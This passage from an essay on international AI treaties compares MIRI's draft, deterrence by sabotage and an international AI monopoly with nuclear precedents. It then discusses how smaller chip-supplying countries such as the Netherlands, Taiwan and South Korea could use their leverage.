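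MIRI's draft would be more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one important way, because the leading countries would have to accept the same monitoring as everyone else. Deterrence by sabotage would be much less equal, because only a few states can spy on and attack a well-guarded AI project, and they would in effect hold a veto over everyone else's projects. A bargain over access would leave the other countries dependent on suppliers that could cut them off during a dispute.

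Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an *international monopoly*, in which one organisation would control the most advanced AI, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for uranium. Inspectors would only have to look for forbidden projects, not judge what permitted ones were doing. No country would officially hold the technology, but whoever controlled the organisation would have extraordinary power, and a dissatisfied country would have no other supplier. Having no treaty could also concentrate power, because one country might build a lead that nobody else could close.

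Governments could reduce the inequality by giving an AI treaty an expiry date, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lacked since 1995. The largest powers would then need the other members' consent to renew it. Several countries could also host the models that a treaty promised to share, under a rule that no single host could withdraw access. The United States and China would probably resist giving up a veto, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

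But smaller countries have more to bargain with over AI than they did over nuclear weapons. The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea has two of the three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory. A registry of new chips would need their cooperation, and they could refuse it unless the largest powers accepted the same inspections. They would have to use this leverage soon, because it will shrink if the United States and China learn to make these machines and chips themselves.
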